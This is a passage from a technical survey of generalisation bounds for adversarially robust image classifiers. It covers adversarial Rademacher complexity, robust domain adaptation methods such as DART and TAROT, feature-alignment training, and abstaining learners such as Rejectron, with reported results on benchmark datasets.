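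A second algorithm needs fewer examples. Its sample size depends on the VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way) and the related dual VC dimension, but its number of queries grows exponentially with these two dimensions. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this growth to polynomial, still multiplied by the Littlestone dimension. For a finite set of thresholds, some dependence on the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable, even if the learner knows the clean distribution exactly.

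A learner who knows the perturbation set doesn't have this problem. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that such a learner needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α examples, where d is the VC dimension. This matches ordinary learning without an attacker, whatever the set is. In the worst case over perturbation sets, robustness therefore requires no extra data, but a learner who doesn't know the set needs queries.

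The learner in this result takes a majority vote over many models, each trained for robustness on a random part of the data. Ordinary adversarial training returns a single model, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier proof that for some classes of VC dimension 1, no method that must return a single model from the class can succeed.

A perfect oracle is also unrealistic for neural networks. PGD can miss damaging perturbations, and someone still has to program the permitted set into the oracle. Montasser and colleagues therefore consider two weaker kinds of access. In one, the learner trains against an imperfect attack algorithm and keeps a model that has resisted enough consecutive attacks. The guarantee covers future attacks by the same algorithm, even though it adapts to the final model, but a better algorithm may succeed far more often.

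In the other setting, the learner deploys a model, learns the true label after each successful attack, and updates the model. The number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, no matter how the attacker changes methods. With 1,024 thresholds, an attacker can succeed at most ten times. The bound requires that some model in H withstands all the attacks. For large networks, the limit is again in the hundreds of millions.

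### Comparison with the discrepancy bound

| Bound | What it needs to know about the new attack | What it limits | What a developer can measure before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | distance from the training attacks, and how well one model can do on both | average error on one attack distribution | error on the training attacks |
| Variation | the target variation, or an expansion function | expected loss on the worst permitted change | loss and variation under the source attack |
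| Continual training | how far it moves the logits | expected loss on the worst permitted change | loss and logit distances for known attacks |
| Perfect oracle | answers to queries about the permitted set | error on the worst permitted change | whether any training example still has a damaging version |
| Updates after deployment | each successful attack, once it has happened | total number of successful attacks | nothing about the new attack |

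The average loss under any attack within T can't exceed the worst-case loss over T, so the bounds on sets cover all such attacks, including white-box attacks and better transfer methods. The discrepancy bound instead needs a new distance for each attack, because each is a new A*.

The training error in the discrepancy bound is easier to measure than the source loss in the variation bound, because it is an average over attacked images that the developer has. The source loss is an average of maxima, which an imperfect attack can only underestimate, as single-step attacks did on ImageNet. A developer who put such an estimate into Theorem 4.2 might get a figure that is not an upper bound.

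Neither bound can be computed for a truly unseen attack, because the discrepancy and the target variation both depend on that attack. The perfect oracle avoids the unknown term only because the learner can query the attacker during training, so the attack is no longer unseen. A learner that updates after deployment doesn't need this access, but it improves only when an attack succeeds.

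## Bounds for attacks computed against the model itself

The sampling argument behind the discrepancy bound requires training attacks that stay fixed when the model changes, but adversarial training computes a new attack for every model, as a white-box attacker does. Learning theorists avoid this problem by defining the loss on a clean image as the model's loss after the attack. The clean images stay fixed, but the complexity penalty and the distance both need new definitions.

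### The loss as a maximum over perturbations

For a model h and a clean example (x, y), the adversarial loss is the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\tilde L(h;x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),y)$$

The worst perturbation differs from model to model, but each model still defines a single function of the clean example. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the ordinary complexity of this new class of functions. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, define it without the absolute value:

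$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\tilde F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\max_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\tilde L(h;x_i,y_i)\right]$$

The usual proof of the generalisation bound also works for adversarial losses, with their Rademacher complexity in the penalty term. The bound covers every attack within the budget, including white-box attacks, provided the developer finds the true maximum loss for each training image.

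Taking the maximum loss over attacks does not increase the penalty for a finite class. A class of 1,000 models has 1,000 adversarial losses, one per model, so with 100,000 examples the earlier limit of 0.008 on the gap between sample loss and expected loss still holds for any attack budget. An infinite class can become richer because each maximum depends on the model's behaviour at many points.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, measure this effect when the attacker has at most k versions of each input and the learner knows them all. Their learner predicts with a random mixture of models from H. To come within α of the lowest achievable error, it needs a number of examples of order

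$$\frac{k\ln(k)\,\text{VC}(H)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2}$$

where VC(H) is the VC dimension. Suppose the attacker may flip one pixel of a black-and-white MNIST digit, or none. Then k is 785 and k ln k is about 5,200. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, k can have 3,780 digits, so the formula is useless. Bounds for attacks of this kind have to use the geometry of the perturbations instead of counting them.

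### Linear classifiers

The maximum has an exact formula for a linear classifier with weights w and labels −1 and +1. The classifier is right when its margin, y⟨w, x⟩, is positive. Changing coordinate j by ε lowers the margin by up to ε|wⱼ|, and these effects add up:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

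The complexity of these reduced margins comes from y⟨w, x⟩, which contributes the ordinary complexity, and from the subtracted term. The subtracted term is the same for every example, so the random signs multiply it by their average, which is typically about 1/√m in size. The extra complexity is therefore at most ε/√m times the largest l1 norm in the class.

That norm depends on how the class limits its weights. Suppose it limits the lp norm, (Σ|wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), to W. With d input coordinates, the l1 norm is largest when all the weights are equal, which makes it W·d^(1−1/p). Yin and colleagues prove that

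$$\max\Big\{\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F),\;c\,\epsilon W\frac{d^{1-1/p}}{\sqrt m}\Big\}\le\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\tilde F)\le\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+\epsilon W\frac{d^{1-1/p}}{\sqrt m}$$

for some constant c between 0 and 1, where F and F̃ now contain the margins before and after the attack.

The attack can't lower the complexity, by a symmetry argument. Reversing all the random signs and replacing w by −w leaves the ordinary part unchanged but turns the subtracted term into an added one. The average of the two maxima is therefore at least the maximum without that term.

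For MNIST, with d = 784, 60,000 examples, ε = 0.3 and W = 1, the extra term is 0.034 if the class limits the Euclidean norm of the weights (p = 2) and 0.0012 if it limits their l1 norm (p = 1). Only the l1 limit removes the dependence on d, but it also shrinks the class. Evenly spread weights of Euclidean norm 1 have an l1 norm of 28, and raising the l1 limit to 28 to include them brings the extra term back to 0.034.

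*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis to perturbations measured in any lr norm and determines when a dimension-dependent term appears. By the derivation above, the factor is d^(1−1/r−1/p) if the exponent is positive, and otherwise it doesn't grow with d. The exponent is zero when both the perturbations and the weights are bounded in Euclidean norm. The dependence on dimension therefore comes from combining a per-pixel limit on perturbations with weights that can spread over many pixels.

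For images, the ordinary complexity grows with dimension too. With a Euclidean limit on the weights, it is roughly Wb√(d/m), where b is the root-mean-square pixel value, and the attack adds at most εW√(d/m). If b is 0.5 and ε is 8/255, the attack adds less than a tenth of the ordinary complexity. The extra term matters more when the Euclidean length of the inputs doesn't grow with d.

The number of examples needed can nevertheless rise sharply for particular data. Yin and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and others that, for two classes drawn from well-separated spherical Gaussian distributions, robust learning needs a number of examples proportional to √d, while the number for ordinary learning doesn't depend on d. They also cite a result by Cullina and others that attacks do not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because the VC dimension describes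 the hardest data for a class of classifiers, and these Gaussians are easy to learn without an attack.

### Neural networks

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for networks whose layers have spectral norms with a product of at most r. For some constant c, the adversarial complexity is at least

$$c\,r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{m}+\epsilon\sqrt{\frac dm}\right)$$

where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the sample. They contrast the √d with an ordinary upper bound that depends on the number of dimensions only through a logarithm. But that upper bound also contains ‖X‖_F, which grows with √d for images of a given brightness. The two terms in the lower bound are then in the ratio b to ε, as for linear classifiers.

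The lower bound is therefore a weak explanation for the large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack seen in practice. Yin and colleagues report that a PGD-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 had about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and 47% on test images.

An upper bound is harder to prove because nobody can compute the exact maximum efficiently, even with one hidden layer. For such networks, Yin and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with a larger one that standard optimisation software can compute. If the absolute weights of the first layer sum to at most b₁ and the second layer's norm is at most b₂, the attack adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√m) to the bound, where γ is the required margin. This term doesn't grow with d. In their MNIST experiments, penalising the l1 norm reduced the gap between training and test performance under attack. The gap also grew with the number of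 input dimensions.

Xiao and colleagues' norm-based bound for deeper networks has no explicit √d factor. But a per-pixel budget of ε allows a Euclidean change of up to ε√d, so converting a per-pixel budget to a Euclidean one reintroduces the factor.

### Pairs of models and a new domain

All these bounds assume that training and test images come from the same clean distribution. To compare two distributions under attack, Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, replace the true label with the answer of another model, as the discrepancy distance does. For two models h and h′, their loss is

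$$\tilde L(h,h';x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(h(x'),h'(x'))$$

With the 0–1 loss, the adversarial loss between two models at an input x is 1 if the attacker can find a permitted version of x on which the models disagree, and 0 otherwise. The adversarial discrepancy between two clean distributions P and Q is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between the average of this loss under P and its average under Q. It is zero whenever P and Q are the same, however powerful the attack, because the same attack budget applies to both distributions.

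The adversarial risk on the target Q is at most the sum of the adversarial risk on the source P, the adversarial discrepancy, and a term for the best robust models in the class. Estimating the bound from samples adds the adversarial complexity of the pairs on each data set and a confidence term.

For two linear classifiers, the attacker minimises the product of their outputs, which is quadratic in the perturbation. Deng and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one when the class limits an lp norm with p between 1 and 2. For larger p, their lower bound subtracts a term, so it doesn't rule out a smaller adversarial complexity. Their theorem is therefore weaker than the claim in their abstract that the adversarial complexity is always greater.

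In their upper bound, the attack adds a term proportional to

$$W^2\sqrt{\frac{d\ln m}{m}}\;\epsilon d^{1-1/p}\big(\epsilon d^{1-1/p}+B_q\big)$$

where B_q is the largest input norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Even an l1 limit on the weights leaves a factor of √d here. Deng and colleagues think the extra factor probably comes from coupling two models. For networks with one hidden layer of u units, their upper bound contains a factor of √(ud), but they leave the lower bound to future work.

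Deng and colleagues conclude that transferring robustness to a new domain is at least as hard as transferring ordinary accuracy. Their evidence is indirect, because the Rademacher complexity is a sampling penalty in an upper bound, and a larger upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger. The penalty also falls towards zero as the samples grow, so it can't explain a loss of robustness that persists with unlimited data, though the adversarial discrepancy and the term for the best robust models could.

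In their experiments on five data sets of digits, accuracy under attack fell by more than clean accuracy in 13 of the 20 pairings of different training and test sets. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier was right on 98.3% of attacked MNIST digits, but on only 31.9% of attacked digits with photographic backgrounds. Its clean accuracy fell less, from 99.0% to 49.5%. A classifier trained on house numbers was more accurate on attacked MNIST digits (46.6%), which are simpler images, than on attacked house numbers (42.6%).

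Deng and colleagues also prove that robustness on the source can improve clean accuracy on the target. If the same labelling function applies to both, a linear classifier's clean error on the target is at most its adversarial error on the source plus a remainder that can only shrink as the attacker's budget grows. Adversarial training on MNIST raised clean accuracy on the digits with photographic backgrounds from 34.7% to 49.5%, but adversarial training of the house-number classifier lowered its clean accuracy on MNIST from 59.6% to 56.2%.

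### Worst-case divergence

Three recent methods use bounds of this kind to train a robust classifier for a target domain where the developer has images but no labels. The source domain might be labelled drawings of household objects, and the target domain photographs of them.

The bound by Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, starts from the clean error on the source sample, $\hat R_P(h)$. Every effect of the attack is in the other terms:

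$$\tilde R_Q(h)\le\hat R_P(h)+\max_{\tilde Q}\Big[d_{H\Delta H}(\hat P,\tilde Q)+2\gamma(\hat P,\tilde Q)\Big]+\text{sampling gap}$$

Here $\tilde R_Q(h)$ is the worst-case error on the target, and $\tilde Q$ ranges over every way of altering the target sample within the budget. The HΔH-divergence is twice the discrepancy for error rates. The ideal joint loss γ is the λ of the older domain adaptation bound, computed for the source sample and the altered target sample.

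That older bound gives a shorter proof and saves a factor of two. For any altered sample Q̃, a model's error on Q̃ is at most its source error plus half the divergence plus γ. Taking the maximum over Q̃ on both sides turns the left side into the adversarial error on the target sample. Adding the sampling gap extends the bound from the sample to the distribution. Wang and colleagues bound the divergence and the joint loss separately and then combine them, which doubles both terms.

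Even with this reduction, the bound is vacuous if H can separate the two samples completely, because half the divergence is then 1.

The training method, also called DART, minimises three quantities that correspond to the terms of the bound:

- the loss on the labelled source images
- an estimate of the divergence, usually from a network that tries to tell source features from target features
- the loss on attacked target images with pseudo-labels, which are labels guessed by an earlier model.

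The attack on the target images maximises the last two together. The pseudo-labels are necessary because computing γ requires target labels. Wang and colleagues replace the earlier model whenever a new one is more accurate on a small labelled set of target images. They also tune the method on that set, although the problem as stated provides no target labels.

They trained 29,700 models on 46 source–target pairs with a budget of 2/255. DART had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on 35 of the pairs. Much of the improvement over training on the source alone came from the pseudo-labels. On VisDA, where one domain is computer-generated images and the other is photographs, adversarial training on the source gave 28.5% accuracy under attack. Training on pseudo-labelled target images gave 69.6%, and the best version of DART gave 71.9%.

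The effect of removing each part of the method varied by dataset pair. From house numbers to MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 98.2% to 90.8% without the divergence estimate and to 81.2% without the pseudo-label term. The divergence estimate mattered more from synthetic digits to MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, where accuracy fell from 66.5% to 44.8% without it and to 53.3% without the pseudo-label term.

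### Robust margin disparity

*TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses a distance that applies the attack to only one of the two models it compares. Let f be the trained model and f′ any other model in the class. The robust margin disparity measures f's error on the worst permitted version of each image, taking the label f′ gives the clean image as the correct answer. An image counts as a full error if f gets it wrong, as no error if f is right by a margin of at least ρ, and as a partial error in between.

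The distance, called the robust margin disparity discrepancy, is the largest value over f′ of

$$\text{disp}^{\text{rob}}_Q(f',f)-\text{disp}_P(f',f)$$

where the source disparity uses clean images. Unlike the discrepancy of Deng and colleagues, it can be positive when P and Q are the same, because it includes the damage the attack does to f.

In return, the joint-error term λ becomes easier to satisfy. It needs one model that does well on clean source and clean target images, whereas γ in DART needs one that does well on clean source images and the worst altered target images. The adversarial error of f on the target is at most its clean margin loss on the source, plus the distance, plus λ, plus Rademacher complexities and confidence terms, plus

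$$\frac{2\epsilon L_f}{\rho}$$

where L_f is the largest rate at which f's scores can change within the budget around any target image.

This last term makes the finite-sample bound vacuous in most realistic cases. If an attack within the budget can change the answer for even one possible target image that f classified with a margin of at least ρ, the scores must change by at least ρ over a distance of at most ε. L_f is then at least ρ/ε, and the term is at least 2. Yang and colleagues use it more modestly, to explain why a developer should start from a network already trained to be robust.

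TAROT, the training method, does start from such a network. It combines the clean source loss, an estimate of the distance, and adversarial training on target images pseudo-labelled by a fixed model. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for both methods and for adversarial training on pseudo-labelled target images alone. For Wang and colleagues, it shows the best version of each approach. The two papers used different starting networks and pseudo-labels, so their rows are not comparable with each other.

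| Study and data | Budget | Pseudo-labels alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five digit sets | 2/255 | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, Office-Home | 2/255 | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, PACS | 2/255 | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, VisDA | 2/255 | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, Office-31 | 16/255 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Yang and colleagues, Office-Home | 16/255 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
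| Yang and colleagues, VisDA | 8/255 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, DomainNet | 4/255 | 19.6% | 22.2% |

Except on the digits, adding the distance gains less than three percentage points. TAROT does much better on the source domain, scoring 51.2% under attack on VisDA's synthetic images, compared with 24.1% for the simpler method. However, only TAROT trains on labelled source images, so domains that neither method trained on are a fairer test. On six such combinations from Office-Home, TAROT was ahead in five, by 0.5 to 3.8 points, and behind in the other by about one point.

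### Distillation from an ordinary model

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, give a bound with no distance term. Let h* be a teacher, a model that does well on clean target images but need not be robust. If a student h gives the wrong answer on an attacked image, either it disagrees with the teacher's answer on the clean version or the teacher is wrong. The same reasoning applies to clean images, so the student's attacked and clean errors add up to at most the sum of

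- the rate at which the student's answer on the attacked image differs from the teacher's on the clean one ("attack defence")
- the rate at which they differ on clean images ("benign maintenance")
- twice the teacher's clean error ("ideal classifier").

The change of domain still affects the teacher's error, which Huang and colleagues bound with the older inequality based on the HΔH-divergence. Their theorem also has no sampling or complexity term, so it doesn't bound the gap between agreement on the training images and agreement on new ones. They describe their theory as the first for this problem, but DART appeared in 2024, and *TAROT* contains the same inequality for attacked images.

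Their training method, confusingly also called DART, trains a teacher by ordinary domain adaptation and freezes it. A student then learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions for clean target images, on both those images and their attacked versions. On Office-31, a teacher trained with the domain adaptation method CDAN scored 88.2% on clean images and 34.7% under attack. The student scored 88.0% and 87.4%. Adding adversarial training directly to CDAN gave 69.9% and 59.1%.

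Huang and colleagues' accuracies under attack are probably too high. On one Office-31 task, their student scored 94.1% on clean images and 94.7% under attack. A worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because it may leave an image unchanged. They also report 36.0% accuracy under attack for an undefended network trained with MDD, at a stated budget of 0.1. Yang and colleagues found 0% for the same method and data under AutoAttack at a smaller budget of 16/255, or about 0.063. Huang and colleagues trained and tested on the same target images, though they didn't use the true labels in training.

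### When the attack changes as well

Huang and colleagues write that their theory holds across different attacks and budgets. The inequality does, but the student's disagreement with the teacher under a new attack can differ from that under the training attack, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be small. The maximum in the bound by Wang and colleagues covers every attack within the chosen budget but none outside it. When they raised the test budget far enough on one pair of domains, every method's accuracy fell to zero.

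In all three papers, the images change between source and target while the type of attack usually stays the same. One could treat a new type of attack as a new domain. For the rotated-digit attack from the first section, the target domain would be digits rotated by 20 degrees, and the permitted set would be the usual pixel changes. The DART bound would then cover any of those pixel changes made after the rotation. But the training method needs a sample of rotated digits, and a developer has no sample of an unseen attack.

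## Reducing the discrepancy in training and testing it in use

Since nobody can measure the discrepancy to an unseen attack in advance, some researchers try to keep it small by training networks whose internal features are nearly the same for clean and attacked inputs. Others compare the inputs that arrive in use with the training data and let the classifier decline to answer if the two differ too much. This second approach has proven guarantees, but for classifiers much simpler than deep image networks.

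### Aligning clean and attacked features

The domain adaptation bound applies to a network's features just as it does to images. Split the network again into a feature extractor φ and a classifier g, and let G be the class of possible classifiers g. The error under an attack A then satisfies

$$R_A(g\circ\varphi)\le R_D(g\circ\varphi)+\text{disc}_G\big(\varphi(D),\varphi(A)\big)+\lambda_\varphi$$

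Here φ(D) and φ(A) are the distributions of clean and attacked features, and λ_φ is the joint error λ for classifiers in G that use those features. G is much smaller than the class of whole networks, which helps keep the discrepancy small, and training can shrink it further by changing φ. DART and TAROT do this when the image domain changes.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, applied the idea to single-step adversarial training. Their method, ATDA, adds three losses to the usual ones, all computed from the logits. Two penalise differences between clean and attacked images in the logits' average and covariance matrix. The third, which needs labels, pulls each image's logits towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres. It is included because matching averages alone could give attacked images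 of cats similar logits to clean images of dogs.

The table compares ATDA with ordinary single-step training and ensemble adversarial training. The FGSM and PGD columns give results for white-box attacks, and the last column gives results for a momentum attack computed on a model that none of the methods used in training.

| Data and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
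| Fashion-MNIST, single-step | 90.9% | 88.8% | 7.4% | 80.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ensemble | 90.8% | 89.0% | 4.3% | 78.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ATDA | 85.5% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 83.3% |
| House numbers, single-step | 86.6% | 52.1% | 44.4% | 78.7% |
| House numbers, ensemble | 88.6% | 47.1% | 34.4% | 80.2% |
| House numbers, ATDA | 82.9% | 57.2% | 53.2% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, single-step | 86.2% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
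| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 86.0% | 46.7% | 43.5% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ATDA | 84.8% | 60.7% | 58.1% | 80.6% |

ATDA's gain against PGD is large on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where single-step training fails badly. Against the transfer attack, which is the kind the theorem on ensemble adversarial training addresses, ATDA gains a few points on one data set, gains almost nothing on another, and loses about five points on the house numbers. All the test attacks stay within the perturbation budget used in training, so they are new only in how they search within it.

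Song and colleagues measured the distance between average clean and attacked logits on Fashion-MNIST, and the figures don't fit the theory very well. For the single-step network, the distance was 5.35 under FGSM and 2.91 under PGD, yet the network classified 88.8% of the FGSM images correctly and only 7.4% of the PGD images. This can happen because a small shift in the logits can change which class scores highest, while a large one may not. ATDA cut both distances below 0.02, but its accuracy under FGSM was ten points lower than the single-step network's.

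### A domain classifier in place of averages

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, let a second network find the differences. Each training round of their method, AFD, has three updates:

1. Train the feature extractor and the classifier on clean images with their labels.
2. Train a domain classifier to tell the features of clean images from those of PGD-attacked images of the same class.
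3. Change the feature extractor so that the domain classifier mistakes attacked features for clean ones.

The label classifier never trains on an attacked image, so its robustness has to come from the alignment. This makes AFD a fairly direct test of the bound. Training takes 31% longer than ordinary adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, the better of AFD's two versions classified 59.4% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 40.1% for ordinary adversarial training and 53.3% for TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Under AutoAttack, TRADES did best with 43.5%, followed by AFD with 37.3% and ordinary adversarial training with 36.1%. AFD's drop of 22 points between two attacks with the same kind of budget suggests that it makes the network's gradients less useful to PGD for finding attacks, much as single-step training did for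 single-step attacks.

Bashivan and colleagues also averaged accuracy over a range of attack strengths for nine attacks, most of which AFD had not trained on. Against PGD, AFD scored 0.56 out of 1 and TRADES scored 0.32. Against AutoAttack, they scored 0.24 and 0.25. AFD therefore did better than TRADES on the weaker unseen attacks but not on the strongest. Across attack types and strengths, the distance estimated by the domain classifier tracked the gap between clean and attacked error. But the researchers could check this only for attacks they could run, and they write that nothing guarantees robustness to attacks they haven't tested.

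ATDA did less well in later tests. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, evaluated it on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and about twice the original budget. It scored 40.1% under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training scored 51.5%. Against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, which neither method used in training, ATDA scored 66.3% and ordinary adversarial training 76.8%. Levi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but ATDA trailed by more than 10 percentage points in both tests.

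Their method, DIAL, adds a domain classifier to existing forms of adversarial training, which they justify with Theorem 8 of Mansour and colleagues. Added to TRADES, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 53.8%. Added to ordinary adversarial training, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.5% to 49.9% but raised clean accuracy from 85.1% to 89.6%. This second version also did better on the unseen Euclidean attack, with 80.5% accuracy compared with 76.8% for ordinary training. However, it started from a higher clean accuracy, and the attack lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 8.3 for ordinary training. The alignment therefore doesn't seem to have made the network less sensitive to the new attack.

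### How alignment can fail

Alignment covers only the attacks used in training. Suppose the labels −1 and +1 are equally common, and each input has two coordinates, both equal to its label. The training attack sets the first coordinate to 0, and an unseen attack sets the second to 0. The sign of the sum of the coordinates gives the right label for clean inputs and under either attack.

A linear feature equal to the second coordinate has the same distribution with and without the training attack, so its discrepancy is zero. The sum of the two coordinates is ±2 on clean inputs and ±1 on attacked ones, so an alignment loss penalises it. A network that minimises the alignment loss therefore keeps only the second coordinate. Under the unseen attack, that feature is 0 for every input, and no classifier that uses it can have an error below 50%. Alignment thus raises the joint error λ_φ for the unseen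 attack from 0 to 0.5, even though a perfect model existed beforehand.

Bashivan and colleagues treat the joint error as a constant because it doesn't depend on the classifier, but it does depend on the feature extractor, which alignment changes. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the joint error goes from the best possible value to the worst. Source inputs lie uniformly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs lie uniformly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both.

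Now let the feature extractor add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features are then uniform between 0 and 1, so every distance between them is zero. But the source label is 1 in the upper half and the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any classifier is wrong on exactly one of the two domains at each point, so its two error rates add up to 1, and reducing the source error raises the target error.

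A developer would notice this with a known attack, because attacked images keep the labels of their originals. ATDA's margin loss and AFD's comparison within classes both use those labels, but neither can do so for an attack that nobody has run.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the joint error of aligned features, but it is positive only if the two domains contain the classes in different proportions. An attack applied to every image leaves the proportions unchanged, so the bound is zero. But an attacker may well be more selective. A spammer, for example, disguises only spam. Suppose half the training mail is spam and all the attacked mail is. Perfectly aligned features force the filter to flag the same share of both sets, so a filter with no errors in training lets half the disguised spam through. For any filter using these features, the error rates on the two sets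 add up to at least 50%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such alignment methods fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ.

Zhao and colleagues also saw this effect in four experiments with digit images whose class proportions differed between source and target. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations of alignment and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) independently reaches similar conclusions, and adds that features can predict labels better on the source than on the target even when some method could solve the problem.

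### Declining to answer

A classifier that must answer every input can't have a low error rate on arbitrary test data, because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) therefore allow the classifier to abstain. They also give the learner the unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain, since a thousand near-copies of one image are suspicious as a group even if each looks normal.

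The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P. A white-box attacker, who knows h and the training data, then replaces any number of n fresh inputs from P with anything at all. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a shared labelling function and realisability. Their algorithm, Rejectron, chooses which inputs to reject:

1. Search H for a model c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
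2. If the disagreement is at most a chosen share α of the test inputs, stop.
3. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and search again.

Each round rejects more than a fraction α of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/α rounds. The true labelling function is always a candidate for c, so when the search stops, h disagrees with it on at most a fraction α of the remaining test inputs. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it rarely rejects fresh inputs from P if H isn't too rich.

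In the earlier threshold example, suppose training on the small shift returned the threshold at 0.45 and the test inputs come from the large shift. The threshold at 0.55 also fits the training data but disagrees with the one at 0.45 on 12.5% of the test inputs. Rejectron rejects the interval between the two thresholds. The classifier makes no errors on the remaining inputs, whereas without abstaining it would misclassify 6.25% of the test inputs. In the harder example, where all target inputs lie at 0.5 and the training data can't determine their label, Rejectron rejects every input.

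If H has VC dimension v, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate and the share of unaltered inputs rejected are both at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

For v = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.059. The guarantee doesn't depend on the distance between the attacks, so it holds for any attack, inside or outside any budget. The distance affects only how often the classifier abstains. Its rejection rate on another distribution Q is at most its rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which can be as large as 1.

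Ordinary learning needs a number of examples of order v/α for an error of α, but this learner needs order v/α² labelled training inputs and the same order of unlabelled test inputs. For α = 0.01, that is a hundred times as many of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can't be improved in general. The error rate is an average over the whole batch, so an attacker who controls 5% of the 100,000 inputs could succeed with every one of them without exceeding the 5.9% limit.

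The method is also sensitive to realisability. If the best model in H has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%.

In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained on eight lower-case letters. Half of the test set consisted of one misclassified image of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a leading abstaining network that does not use the test batch, misclassified these copies. A simple classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs detected most of them while rejecting few normal letters. This attack is easy to detect, though, because the copies form dense clusters, which an attack on many different images would not produce.

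The learner in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) also receives the whole test batch, but it labels every input instead of abstaining. It does this by finding a model whose predictions stay the same under the permitted changes. The learner needs the set of permitted changes, so the original difficulty with unseen attacks returns.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron needs an exact solution to the search in step 1, and for many classes nobody knows how to find one quickly. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for less so that the computation becomes feasible. Their learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and either returns a classifier or rejects the test data altogether. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

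- If it accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most α, whatever that distribution is.
- If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

A learner that always rejected would break the second condition. Nothing prevents it from rejecting a harmless change, however.

The main technique compares moments, which are averages of products of input coordinates. The learner rejects if any moment up to degree k differs noticeably between training and test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. This works for a labelling function that lies between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between them is a polynomial, so it stays small on the test distribution when the moments match. An MNIST image has about 310,000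 moments up to degree 2 and about 16 billion up to degree 4.

The table gives the running times in terms of the input dimension d and the permitted error α. When the labels need not fit the class exactly, the error guarantee also includes a multiple of the joint error λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that some such term is unavoidable.

| Model class | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
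| Half-spaces through the origin | log-concave, such as Gaussian | any | polynomial in d/α |
| All half-spaces | Gaussian | fit the class | d to the power O(log 1/α) |
| All half-spaces | Gaussian or random bits | any | d to the power of about 1/α² |
| Intersections of ℓ half-spaces | Gaussian or random bits | any | d to the power of about ℓ⁶/α² |
| Decision trees of size s | random bits | any | d to the power O(log(s/α)) |

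With d = 784 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the second row gives about 5 million steps and the third about 10²⁸⁹.

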